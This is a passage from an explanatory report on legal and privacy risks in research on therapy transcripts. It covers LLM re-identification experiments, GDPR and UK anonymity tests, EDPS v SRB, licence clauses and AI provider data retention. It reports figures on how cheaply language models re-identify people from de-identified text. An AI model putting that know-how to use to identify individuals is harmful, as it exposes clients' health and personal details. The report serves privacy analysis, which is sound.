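Lermen and colleagues' model identified 67% of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News after the team had removed direct identifiers from their profiles. The team says its success rates may be too high, because all of those users had once linked their account to their LinkedIn page, and people who do that are probably less careful about what they post. The same paper cites a study of court decisions in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised rulings. Court rulings may be a fairer comparison for therapy than scientists'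 interviews, because the people in them haven't published papers about their cases.

None of these studies reports a case in which an outsider used a research transcript to find a therapy client. Privacy researchers made the identifications and didn't publish the names. This gives some reassurance about strangers, who have little to gain from identifying a client, but much less about people who know the client. A man who recognises his ex-wife in a transcript has no reason to report it, and she may never find out how he learned what he knows.

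Data use agreements deter some people, such as university researchers with a job and a reputation to lose, but they do not deter someone who obtains a leaked copy. Breaches are also hard to detect, because recognising a person while reading leaves no trace. The agreements therefore work best on the people least likely to attempt re-identification, though they also give a university a clear reason to act if someone does.

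Trying to re-identify people has become much cheaper. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile for searches they estimate could take a human investigator hours. At that price, someone could try to re-identify all 37 clients in Chen and colleagues' study for under $150, although longer transcripts would cost more. Models are also improving. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) identified 42% of the interviewees, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95%. The older model is a small one, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

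A publisher can't recall transcripts that people have already downloaded, and new sources that could reveal the speakers' names keep appearing. One scientist in Li's study seemed to be describing a paper that was still under review. Once that paper is published, the interview will be easier to link to the scientist than it was when Anthropic released it.

Misidentifying someone can also do harm. Lermen and colleagues' model gave 25 wrong names in the Hacker News test, about one in ten of its identifications. With therapy transcripts, a wrong match could attach someone else's account of abuse or addiction to a person who has never seen a therapist. HIPAA's Expert Determination covers only the risk of identifying the person the information is about, so it leaves out this harm.

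On this evidence, a stranger would probably fail to identify the client in a typical de-identified transcript, but a determined stranger with a large corpus would probably identify a few clients. Restricting access to the transcripts protects clients from recognition by relatives, former partners and close colleagues much more than redaction does. Under the European legal test, whether transcripts count as anonymous also depends on how likely anyone is to try to re-identify the clients.

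### What nobody has tested on therapy transcripts

None of these experiments tried to identify clients from real therapy transcripts, and there are good ethical reasons not to, since every success would breach a patient's privacy. But this leaves the most important estimates for a therapy corpus without direct evidence. None of the experiments gave a model dozens of sessions with one client, measured how often strangers can identify clients who have no public profile, or tested whether relatives recognise a client from a transcript with names and places removed.

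Researchers could test much of this without exposing a patient. They could extend Wen and Li's method to artificial therapy sessions, about 40 for each invented client, and measure how re-identification success rises with each added session. The invented clients would need to have very little public information about them, like most real clients. To test whether relatives could recognise a client, researchers could ask volunteers to hold practice sessions about their own lives, approve the de-identified transcripts, and let friends try to identify them. Even a small study like this would give ethics review boards an estimate of how often the people most likely to recognise a client would succeed.

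## Anonymity and research use under European and UK law

European law has no equivalent of Safe Harbor's list, so a clinic can delete all 18 kinds of identifier and still hold data that the law protects. The GDPR applies to a transcript if anyone could identify the people in it by means reasonably likely to be used.

### The identifiability test

*Schrödinger's data* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, splits the test for personal data into whether the data relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. A therapy transcript relates to the client, and usually to several relatives, so the answer nearly always depends on whether any of them can be identified.

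According to Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation*, the Court of Justice of the EU considers "all objective factors" when deciding whether someone is identifiable, including the cost, the time required and the available technology. Re-identification researchers measure much the same things. Li's attempts on the scientists' interviews were so quick and cheap that cost is no longer much of an obstacle when a match exists. But the lack of public sources about most therapy clients still counts in favour of anonymity.

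The Court also held in *Breyer* (2016) that a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids it or it takes disproportionate effort. Secure storage, a short list of users and a ban on re-identification can therefore help make a transcript anonymous for one research team. Safe Harbor does not take these measures into account. If the team puts the transcript online, those protections are lost, and the test also covers identification by "another person", which could include a client's former husband.

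A therapy transcript that isn't anonymous is health data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using health data unless an exception applies, and it gives the same protection to information about sex, religion and politics, which clients also discuss.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, is replacing the strict opinion on anonymisation that its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, issued in 2014. Under that opinion, a clinic that kept its original recordings couldn't normally release an anonymous extract from them, because the clinic could match the two. The EDPB published a draft replacement on 7 July 2026, and Berlin's data protection commissioner took a leading role in writing it (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2026, in German). Under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous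 for another (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

The draft also recommends that organisations document how they anonymised a dataset and reassess it periodically, because re-identification techniques keep improving, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026). HIPAA has no similar recommendation for Safe Harbor data. Public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, so the final text may differ.

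### EDPS v SRB

The draft's relative approach comes from a case that arose from the failure of Banco Popular Español in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensating them. It sent some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the bank's resolution.

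Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice set that ruling aside on 4 September 2025. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), its press release, summarises the reasoning in three steps:

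1. **Opinions relate to the people who hold them.** The Court held that personal views are "necessarily closely linked" to their author, so the EDPS didn't have to examine the content, purpose or effect of each comment. Clients express personal views for most of a session, so a lab could hardly argue that a stretch of talk about, say, a brother's politics has nothing to do with the client.
2. **Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in every case.** Replacing names with codes can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, depending on the circumstances.
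3. **The duty to inform people depends on the sender's view of the data.** The SRB knew who had written the comments when it collected them. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that, for the second step, Deloitte must be unable to undo the pseudonymisation and unable to identify people by other means, such as cross-checking the comments against other information. A university lab that receives transcripts without the clinic's key easily meets the first condition. The second condition is much harder to meet with transcripts, because 43 therapy sessions reveal far more about a person's life than a shareholder's comment on compensation probably does.

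For clinics, the duty to inform may be the most important part of the ruling. A European clinic that plans to send coded transcripts to a university must tell its clients, even if the university could never identify them, whereas an American clinic can de-identify transcripts and pass them on without telling anyone.

The Court sent the case back to the General Court, so it didn't settle whether Deloitte could have identified the commenters. The case arose under the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way the GDPR does.

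Garrigues, another law firm, points out that people may struggle to exercise their rights against the recipient, because a lab that can't tell which client is which can't find one client's sessions to delete them. The clinic can still identify the sessions if it keeps the codes linking them to clients, so a sensible contract would let it send the lab a client's code with an instruction to delete everything under it.

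### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal. The new definition could have taken many coded transcripts outside the GDPR for the labs that receive them.

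In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS objected to the proposed new definition of personal data, writing that it should state what personal data is "instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports. The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, deleted the new definition from their first compromise text. The digital rights group EDRi notes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the text also dropped a proposed definition of scientific research.

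The Council was due to agree its position in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time (AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* lists them). The position it agreed on 21 October keeps the current definition and adds a provision on pseudonymisation. A June draft of that provision, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), deals with a holder who passes pseudonymised data to someone who can identify the people in it. A lab that shares its coded transcripts with the clients' former clinic would be an example.

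The European Parliament hasn't settled its position on the Digital Omnibus. Two of its committees published a joint draft report in June (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026), and the privacy group noyb has since analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy (*Ranking*, 2026). Final negotiations can't start until Parliament agrees on a position. National leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely.

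For now, researchers should apply the existing definition of personal data as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*. The Council's position also includes new safeguards meant to allow the use of sensitive data in training AI models. If these safeguards survive the negotiations, they could matter more for therapy transcripts than the dispute over the definition.

### Research with personal data

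A researcher whose transcripts are personal data needs four things under the GDPR:

- **A legal basis (Article 6).** The usual choices are the client's consent, a task in the public interest, which suits public universities, and legitimate interests.
- **An exception to the ban on using health data (Article 9).** This can be the client's explicit consent, or an EU or national law that permits research with suitable safeguards.
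- **Research safeguards (Article 89).** The researcher must use no more data than the study needs, pseudonymise it where possible, and use anonymous data if that would serve the purpose.
- **An impact assessment (Article 35).** The researcher must assess the risks to clients before starting if the work is likely to be high-risk, as a large collection of therapy transcripts almost certainly is.

Under draft EDPB guidelines from April 2026, reusing data for scientific research is presumed compatible with the original purpose, even if that purpose had nothing to do with research (EDPB factsheet, 2026). DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026) explains that the researcher still needs a legal basis, which limits the presumption's value when the original basis was consent. If a client agreed to a recording so that a supervisor could review it, the clinic can't treat that agreement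 as consent to research.

Clinics can ask for broad consent when they don't yet know the exact project. Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* notes that "scientific research" alone isn't specific enough, and that the form must name a field or an expected objective. The researcher should then check each new project against the form. "Research on how psychotherapy works" might be specific enough, but whether it would cover training a chatbot is debatable.

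The EDPB's guidelines on scientific research don't cover national research law or the rules specific to health data, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). This is a large gap for research on therapy transcripts, because those national rules often determine whether a researcher can use the transcripts without consent.

### Collecting sessions in a German hospital

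*GDPR compliant collection of Therapist-Patient-Dialogues* (Mayer, Warikoo and colleagues, 2022) describes how a psychiatry department at University Hospital Frankfurt began recording sessions for computer scientists at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The paper predates *EDPS v SRB*, but the steps it describes are still a useful guide to what such a project involves.

Two ethics committees reviewed the project. The hospital's committee reviewed the study protocol, patient information sheet and consent form. The university's committee concentrated on the use of AI on data from vulnerable people, and the team had to explain that no AI method would influence anyone's treatment. The team also had to explain why its software wouldn't be a medical device under EU law. Ethics approval didn't cover data protection, so the hospital's data protection officer also had to approve a document describing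 every step from data collection to deletion.

Patients signed a form that allowed use of their data only for the purpose on the information sheet. One purpose of the study was to look for links between language and suicide risk, but the team concluded that the sheet shouldn't mention this because patients might think their therapist considered them suicidal. The concern is understandable, but the omission is hard to reconcile with consent to a stated purpose, and a patient might reasonably regard suicide risk as the most important thing to know about the study. The sheet also stated that the study carried no risk to patients, which is difficult to defend given what researchers have since learned about re-identification.

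The hospital removed names and addresses and had a person check the result, because the team considered automatic tools too error-prone. To make the pseudonymised data anonymous, someone then had to delete events that could identify the patient. Mayer and colleagues expected more of these events in forensic psychiatry, where patients' histories may include crimes. The paper covers the start of the collection and gives no figures on how well the removal worked.

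Under the GDPR a voice can identify a person, so the hospital couldn't share the recordings. The plan was to send measurements of the sound instead. That now looks less safe than it did in 2022, because Mandal and colleagues, including one of the same researchers, warn that some common audio measurements can reveal a patient's age and gender and even be used to reconstruct speech.

The two universities signed a cooperation contract, and each project member had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The hospital encrypted the data and sent the password separately. Darmstadt had to run its experiments on its own computers and delete the data afterwards, while the hospital had to keep its copy for ten years. These terms were strict for data that the team called anonymous, but they were wise, because under the 2014 opinion the hospital's copy would probably have kept the Darmstadt data within the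 GDPR. Under *EDPS v SRB*, Darmstadt would have a better argument that the data was anonymous in its hands, and the contract and security measures would support that argument.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will let researchers apply to a public body for health data instead of negotiating with each hospital. Each member state must set up at least one of these health data access bodies. Their permits can cover scientific research, including the training and testing of algorithms. The regulation bans some uses, such as advertising and decisions about insurance.

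The access body supplies anonymous data if that is enough for the project, and pseudonymised data if it isn't. Free-text transcripts will probably be supplied in pseudonymised form, because it is hard to remove every identifying detail from them. Researchers work in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that logs what users do, and can take out only results that contain no personal data. It is unclear whether they could take out a model trained on transcripts, because regulators and lawyers disagree about when a model contains personal data.

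The regulation doesn't require clients' consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason and can change their mind later. Countries may override an opt-out for certain public-interest purposes. The regulation doesn't require a separate opt-out for therapy records, so a client who is willing to share blood tests but not therapy records may have to withhold both.

Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029, but those for some kinds of data, including genetic data and data from research cohorts, apply from 26 March 2031. The duty to supply data falls mainly on hospitals and larger providers, because individuals and businesses with fewer than ten staff are generally exempt. A solo therapist's transcripts will therefore usually stay out of the system unless national law brings them in.

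This design suits therapy transcripts better than Safe Harbor does, because it limits who can read the text. It can't help with corpora that publishers have already released.

### The UK rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended its own version. *EDPS v SRB* doesn't bind UK courts, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, had already said that anonymity depends on who holds the data. Its anonymisation guidance, published in March 2025, uses a "motivated intruder" test, in which the clinic imagines a reasonably competent person who wants to identify the client but has no prior knowledge of them. This person can search the internet, visit libraries and ask questions, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and doesn't break the law.

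A motivated intruder can now easily use a language model with web search, so a transcript that would have passed the test a few years ago might fail today. The test alone also leaves out people who already know a lot about the patient, such as a sister or former husband, so a clinic should consider them separately.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's research rules, and its main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Scientific research now means any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, including commercial research, so an AI company's study of therapy transcripts could qualify. People can consent to an area of research when the exact purpose isn't yet known. Researchers must still use anonymous data if it would be enough for the research, and the research must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress.

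In the UK, therapists also owe clients a duty of confidentiality that is separate from data protection law. In England and Wales, a researcher who wants identifiable patient information without consent generally needs special approval. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. HIPAA has no comparable rule for recipients it does not cover.

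### One transcript in three places

Suppose an American clinic applies Safe Harbor literally to the choir director's transcript from the earlier example. The transcript still mentions the stage collapse in 2019, the injured friend Marcus and the word "Dayton". The clinic concludes that it meets the standard and sends copies to universities in Germany, the UK and the United States.

In Germany, the transcript is personal data, because someone is reasonably likely to use a search engine, which could identify the client in a few minutes. The GDPR applies to a German university wherever the client lives. The university therefore needs a legal basis, an exception to the ban on using health data, and probably an impact assessment. German federal law allows research with health data without consent if the research interest substantially outweighs the client's, and the state laws that govern most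 public universities have similar rules. If the university received the expert's version, which omits the accident, and kept it on a restricted server, it could reasonably argue that the transcript was anonymous in its hands.

The result under UK law is much the same, because a motivated intruder would find the news coverage. The university could probably rely on the UK research provisions, and a researcher there who set out to name the choir director might commit a crime.

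The Privacy Rule doesn't limit how an American university that isn't covered by HIPAA uses the transcript, though the clinic may have set limits by contract. The Common Rule might still apply to the study, since a researcher could readily find out who the client is.

If the client had therapy in Frankfurt, the hospital would have to tell the client that the American university was the recipient. While the transcript was personal data, the hospital could export it only under the GDPR's rules on transfers outside the EU. Those rules usually require a contract with standard terms or an EU decision that the recipient's protections are adequate. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* (2025) considers how *EDPS v SRB* affects such exports. It isn't settled whether the transfer rules still apply when the sender can identify the client but the American recipient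 can't.

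## What research licences allow

Research teams often get therapy transcripts from a publisher or university archive rather than from a clinic. They use them under a licence, a contract that sets out who may use the text and how. The licence is separate from privacy laws such as HIPAA and the GDPR, so a team can comply with one and still breach the other.

### Licence, copyright and privacy

Copyright controls copying, and it belongs to whoever created the words or to someone they transferred it to. In the UK, people generally own the copyright in what they say once somebody records it, so a client may own the copyright in much of a transcript. US law on spoken words is less settled. Privacy law protects the people the words describe, whoever owns the copyright. A licence binds only the parties that signed it, usually a publisher and a university library, and, through the library, its readers.

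The client isn't a party to the licence, so if a student emails a transcript to a friend, the publisher can claim breach of contract, but the client has no claim under the licence. The publisher also can't consent to research on the client's behalf. It can only permit copying of text that it has the right to license. Whether the client agreed to research use depends on what the therapist asked years earlier.

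Publishers' warranties are narrow. Alexander Street's sample contract warrants that the company has the right to enter into the agreement and deliver the collection "as is". It disclaims all other warranties and caps the company's liability at the licence fee. The American Psychological Association promises customers that permitted use won't infringe copyright or other proprietary rights. Neither publisher warrants that clients consented to research.

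### The clauses

Alexander Street's *License Info* is a sample of the contract that libraries sign, which the company customises for each library. It is undated but probably older than another sample, Alexander Street Press' *Customer License Agreement* (2016), because it lists only the first volume of the transcripts. Universities can stay on old terms for years. UC San Diego signed Alexander Street Press' *Customer License Agreement* in May 2009 and was still adding products to it in 2017.

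ProQuest now runs Alexander Street, and ProQuest's general *Terms and Conditions* may or may not apply to a particular library's transcripts. The table compares those terms with the undated Alexander Street sample and with the American Psychological Association's *PsycTHERAPY Database Single Site License Agreement* (2019), the contract for APA PsycTherapy, the database of demonstration sessions described earlier.

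| Clause | Alexander Street sample | ProQuest general terms | APA PsycTherapy, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Students, staff, affiliated researchers, public library cardholders, walk-in visitors | Students, staff, visiting scholars, public library users, walk-in visitors | People with a legitimate educational purpose who accept a disclaimer |
| Purpose | Research, education, other non-commercial use | Internal research and education | Education and research, no commercial use |
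| Copying | A limited number of copies of portions of text | Reasonable portions, no systematic downloading | No copying of transcripts, even under fair use |
| Text mining | No clause | Barred, except on purchased content that the library has loaded locally | No clause, but the copying ban gets in the way |
| Sharing | No distribution or sublicensing | No redistribution, apart from very small amounts to a colleague | No separate distribution of transcripts or excerpts |
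| Derived works | Barred | Barred if they compete with ProQuest's products | Barred |
| Identifying clients | No clause | No clause | No disclosure of identifying information |
| After termination | Erase all electronic copies | After a breach, destroy the files and anything derived from them | No continuing access |

Neither Alexander Street sample licence prohibits identifying clients, and HIPAA doesn't either. The range of authorised users increases the risk, because Alexander Street sells the transcripts to public and school libraries as well as universities. A client's former husband could read them with a card from a subscribing public library.

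The demonstration sessions in APA PsycTherapy have far more contractual protection. Before watching, viewers must accept ProQuest's *American Psychological Association Disclaimer*, which requires them to treat the material as confidential and watch where nobody unauthorised can see or hear. The disclaimer states that most of the people in the client role are volunteers with no professional relationship with the therapist. It is strange that these volunteers get such protections while the real clients in the other collection don't.

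Alexander Street's ban on derived works is hard to apply to AI research. In copyright law, a derivative work recasts an existing one, as a translation or an abridgement does. A paraphrased transcript probably counts, but a table of empathy scores probably doesn't, because it contains none of the original wording. The law is unsettled on whether a model trained on the transcripts counts. On one reading, the clause also forbids any change to the text, so a lab that removed more identifying details to protect the clients would be in breach. A publisher is unlikely to enforce it that way.

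Researchers have nonetheless built new datasets from Alexander Street material. *Domain-Specific Improvement on Psychotherapy Chatbot Using Assistant* (2024) started from 1,179 video transcripts, mostly of talks and presentations, with 188,421 dialogue turns in total, and used GPT-4's API to write instructions and inputs for them. The sample contract allows for separate agreements, and one may have covered these videos, so the sample alone can't show whether the project was in breach.

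The deletion clauses take effect when the contract ends, and none of the three contracts requires deletion at a client's request. ProQuest can remove material from its service after an adverse claim by a third party. This might help a client who complained, but it wouldn't delete copies that researchers had already made.

### Where the Alexander Street sessions came from

McAuliffe's 2008 white paper, published by SAGE and Alexander Street Press, describes the collection as a mixture of "actual and training sessions", some transcribed from DVDs and conference presentations. The 2014 Alexander Street brochure mentions only real sessions and reports that everything in the second volume dates from 2012 or later. *COMPASS* (2024), which used more than 950 sessions to model the relationship between patients and therapists, gives a range of 1970 to 2012 for the material and describes clients aged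 11 to over 80. A child of 11 can't normally consent to publication alone, so a parent or guardian would have had to agree.

*COMPASS* also reports that at least 75% of the therapists are anonymous, which suggests that the collection names some of the others. Naming a therapist in an ordinary practice would make the clients much easier to identify, though it hardly matters for a famous therapist demonstrating a technique on stage.

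According to McAuliffe, each session also has a heading that gives the year, the type of therapy, the client's gender, age range, marital status and sexual orientation, and the therapist's gender, experience and education. Safe Harbor permits these details, but an intruder could combine them to rule out many people before reading the transcript. *Modeling Linguistic (A)Synchrony*, a case study of three client-therapist pairs from the collection, could describe all three clients as heterosexual white American women in their twenties with anxiety disorder and depression.

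Chen and colleagues had no gender data, so their copy of the transcripts may have lacked these headings, or the headings may be missing for their 37 clients.

The publisher gives only brief assurances about privacy. The 2014 brochure cites the American Psychological Association's guidelines on use and anonymity, and Alexander Street's *Counseling & Therapy* brochure, from about 2016, adds that the transcripts "are HIPAA compliant". The later brochure doesn't mention Safe Harbor, Expert Determination or anyone who checked the transcripts. Many of the sessions predate HIPAA.

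The association's ethics code doesn't require a client's consent to publication if the publication disguises the client. All of the sessions could therefore comply with the code even if no client had agreed to appear in a database.

Alexander Street's public material doesn't include the consent form or a way for clients to withdraw. It also has no information on who removed the names or whether clients knew that libraries would subscribe to their sessions. Some clients may have given full and specific consent. Researchers have mostly relied on the publisher's word, and *Modeling Linguistic (A)Synchrony* simply quotes the brochure's sentence about the guidelines. A university library, as the paying customer, could ask the publisher for the consent form.

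### Corpora with other terms

DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews from the University of Southern California, is a common test set for software that detects depression. The participants knew they were taking part in a study, and were interviewed about distress by an animated character that a researcher controlled from another room. The university shares the data with academic and non-profit researchers who sign an agreement, and those researchers can't pass it on.

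AnnoMI consists of 133 conversations that demonstrate motivational interviewing, a counselling style for helping people change their habits. Its makers transcribed public YouTube and Vimeo videos with the owners' permission, and anyone can download the dataset. That permission covers copyright but not necessarily the privacy of the people on screen, although many of the conversations are staged, which reduces the privacy risk.

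South Korea's AI Hub has the most thorough documentation of real counselling sessions. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* describes 1,661 sessions with people who had depression, anxiety or addiction and with a comparison group. The dataset's makers transformed or masked the voices in the audio, but privacy rules kept the recordings out of the public release. They released models trained on the transcripts, including one that predicts the risk of depression, along with its weights. AI Hub's general terms require a separate agreement before anyone takes its data out of South Korea, and sending it to an American company's API could count as doing so.

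The Korean study omits the full transcripts and summaries from its supplementary files, although the dataset was already public and its release did not require the omission.

| Corpus | How researchers get it | Who gave permission |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Street transcripts | Through a subscribing library | Therapists supplied the sessions; what clients agreed to isn't public |
| APA PsycTherapy | Through a subscribing library | Participants agreed to filming and to distribution for educational and clinical purposes |
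| DAIC-WOZ | By signing an agreement with the university | Research participants |
| AnnoMI | By open download | Owners of the videos |
| AI Hub counselling data | From the platform, with limits on use abroad | Participants, when the makers collected the data |

Participants in APA PsycTherapy agreed to distribution for educational and clinical purposes, which probably doesn't include training a chatbot. Any team that wants to build a dialogue dataset like *DiaCBT* from the database needs the association's written permission to copy its transcripts. *American Psychological Association (APA) PsycTHERAPY*, a University of British Columbia Library guide, also tells the university's readers that text mining requires permission or the purchase of a separate package.

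### Text mining in the US, the EU and the UK

Scoring transcripts with software is a form of text and data mining, the use of computers to find patterns in large amounts of text. It involves copying, which copyright law normally restricts. US law permits some copying without the owner's consent as fair use, depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

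Samberg and Zimmerman, in *Text & Data Mining*, a chapter for librarians who negotiate licences, cite court decisions that copying works to mine them is fair use. They conclude that a contract with an ordinary fair use clause and no mention of mining preserves the right to mine, so a librarian who fears an argument with the publisher can leave mining out of the contract. Other libraries ask for the right in writing. The model licence from the Center for Research Libraries (CRL, 2025) expressly lets authorised users mine the material.

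The Alexander Street sample permits use "consistent with U.S. Fair Use Provisions", so Samberg and Zimmerman's advice fits it fairly well. However, the sample makes that permission subject to its list of restrictions and reserves to the company any right it doesn't expressly grant. A library that signed ProQuest's general terms is in a much weaker position because those terms ban mining except on local copies of purchased material.

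US copyright law has no rule that voids a contract term for taking away fair use, so a researcher could win a copyright case on fair use and still be in breach of contract. The penalty would probably fall on the library. Alexander Street can end the licence if a customer doesn't fix a breach within seven days of written notice, so a whole campus could lose the collection over one lab's breach.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research, and contracts can't override that right. A second exception covers everyone, including companies, but rights holders can opt out of it. In the UK, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis if the research is non-commercial, and contract terms that would prevent this are unenforceable.

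The APA's 2019 contract for PsycTherapy has a version governed by English law. Under the UK rule, that version's ban on copying transcripts would be unenforceable against a British researcher who copied them for non-commercial text analysis. The duty not to disclose participants' identities would still apply.

These exceptions cover only copyright and related rights, so a British university that may lawfully copy a transcript for analysis must still comply with the UK GDPR and the duty of confidentiality. The UK exception also stops applying if the researcher transfers the copy to someone else without the copyright owner's authorisation. That appears to include transfers to an AI company, so a British lab could run a model on its own computers under the exception but might need the publisher's permission to use an API.

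### Is an API request a disclosure?

The argument against calling it a disclosure to send transcripts to an AI provider is that the provider works as a tool. A university that keeps its files on Microsoft's servers hasn't disclosed them to Microsoft in any ordinary sense, and researchers couldn't use email if every outside computer counted as a third party. An AI model returns a score and, if the contract is strict enough, nobody at the company reads the text or uses it again.

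When a researcher sends transcripts to an outside model, the model's provider receives a complete copy. The provider is a separate company that never signed the licence, and it may keep the text for some time. Publishers wrote most of the older licences before researchers could realistically send thousands of transcripts to an outside model, so words like "distribute" don't clearly include or exclude this use.

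The email comparison holds only if the university has a contract with the provider that controls storage, access and reuse. A researcher who pastes a session into a personal chatbot account has no such contract. Brigham Young University Library's *Database License Terms* makes a similar distinction, allowing readers to use AI on library databases only in the database provider's own system or in the university's enterprise edition of an AI tool.

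Licence limits differ between institutions. The University of British Columbia forbids readers from entering any part of its licensed ProQuest databases into third-party AI platforms such as ChatGPT, according to UBC Library's *Proquest Multiple Databases via BC ELN*.

*Text and data mining*, from the historical archive publisher AM, allows academic researchers to use AM's material with large language models but not to enter it into "a data retaining AI model". The normal licence still applies, and bulk data requires a request form. Restricting retention addresses the actual risk more directly than banning named products. AM doesn't define retention, though, so it isn't clear whether researchers could use a provider that deletes everything after a few weeks.

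PhysioNet distributes de-identified hospital records to approved researchers, who must agree not to share the data with anyone, not to try to identify patients, and to report any identifying details they come across. In April 2023 PhysioNet announced that the ban on sharing covers sending records through the APIs of companies such as OpenAI. It accepted certain cloud services instead, including Amazon Bedrock, and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service if human review is turned off.

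The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) applies its strictest rules to controlled-access genomic data. Since January 2025, institutions have had to attest that any system handling the data, including an outside company's, meets a federal security standard. A 2025 notice also treats generative AI models trained on the data as derivatives of it. Researchers can't share those models outside the approved project or keep them after it ends.

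The notice doesn't cover therapy transcripts, but its reasoning also applies to them, because a developer can't assume that a model trained on private records won't reveal any of those records. AI Hub published its trained models with the counselling transcripts, which reflects a different judgement about the risk.

ProQuest has adopted something like the NIH rule for commercial reasons. Its *Supplemental Terms of Use* (2026), updated on 6 July, cover TDM Studio, a service in which researchers mine eligible databases on ProQuest's system. Researchers can export summaries and extracted facts that couldn't substitute for the original text, but they need permission to export language models trained on publishers' content. Empathy scores would easily qualify for export. If a publisher put therapy transcripts into a service like this, researchers could measure the transcripts without holding copies,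 which would protect clients better than a clause about sharing.

### Chen and colleagues' licence claim

The licence claim in the study of 37 clients closely follows the authorised-use clause in Alexander Street's undated sample licence, including its references to international law and performance. The publisher's 2016 version replaces "international law" with any equivalent law in the customer's country. The team's university therefore probably signed the earlier wording, though only the signed contract could confirm this.

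The study's purpose fits the clause. Academics measured how therapists and clients talk, published the results and sold nothing.

Chen and colleagues' claim that all the co-authors are authorised users is plausible if each was affiliated with a subscribing university. The sample licence gives rights only to the customer, so co-authoring a paper with a subscriber isn't enough. Other teams have a weaker basis for access. *Move by Move*, for example, reports that its researchers accessed the transcripts under one author's university licence. The 27 students who each spent 15 to 17 hours rating samples for Chen and colleagues also needed to be authorised users, and probably were if they were enrolled at the same university.

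The claim is weaker on copying. The sample licence allows a limited number of copies of portions of the text and requires written consent for "more extended use". The team processed 1,610 complete sessions, more than a third of the roughly 4,500 that the publisher advertised in about 2016. However, fair use is a good argument for copying that much text to analyse it, and the 2016 sample seems to apply the limit only to loans between libraries.

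How the team obtained the files also matters, but the paper doesn't specify this. A library that bought permanent rights could ask Alexander Street for the data on a storage device, for $500 per product under the undated sample, and load it onto a local server. Downloading the sessions one after another from the website would be riskier. University of Alberta Library's *Alexander Street* warns the library's readers not to download systematically or keep substantial portions, and Brigham Young has a similar rule for all its databases.

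The ethics statement omits the restrictions on the sample's permission, including the bans on distribution and derived works. Chen and colleagues' ratings are very unlikely to be derived works. Distribution is a closer question, because the text went to OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic received the samples that the team used to compare models. In publishing, distributing a work normally means supplying copies to readers, and sending text through an API to get a score isn't much like that, so the study probably didn't breach the sample's distribution clause. Under ProQuest's general terms, which prohibit text mining and communicating retrieved material, the same study would probably have needed permission.

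Chen and colleagues write that the API doesn't use submitted data for training, but the provider could still be a third party that the licence didn't allow to receive the transcripts. The sample licence lets a customer share the text with written consent from the publisher or the copyright owner. The ethics statement doesn't mention any such consent. A team starting a similar study could ask for it in advance, naming each AI company that would receive the text.

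## Sending transcripts to commercial AI models

Once a transcript reaches an AI company, the company's terms govern what happens to it. Most providers promise not to train their models on text sent through an API, and researchers usually quote that promise. A company can keep that promise and still store a transcript for two years, let employees read it, and hand it over to a court.

### What happens to one request

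Chen and colleagues rated emotions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ran on Google's servers. Their software sent the model each client turn along with the five turns before it. The prompt asked for evidence from the conversation, so the answers could repeat what the client had said. The software sent every request three times, and successive requests overlapped, so Google received each turn about nine times.

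The company that runs the model checks requests for misuse. According to Google's *Additional usage policies*, automated systems scan requests to the Gemini API for hate speech, harassment, and sexually explicit or dangerous content. Google keeps the prompts, any added context and the answers for 55 days, and authorised employees may read what the systems flag. OpenAI keeps similar logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people.

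Therapy transcripts probably set off these checks more often than most research data. A client who describes abuse or a wish to hurt someone may use words that a misuse detector flags. Employees may therefore be most likely to see the sessions that clients most want to keep private.

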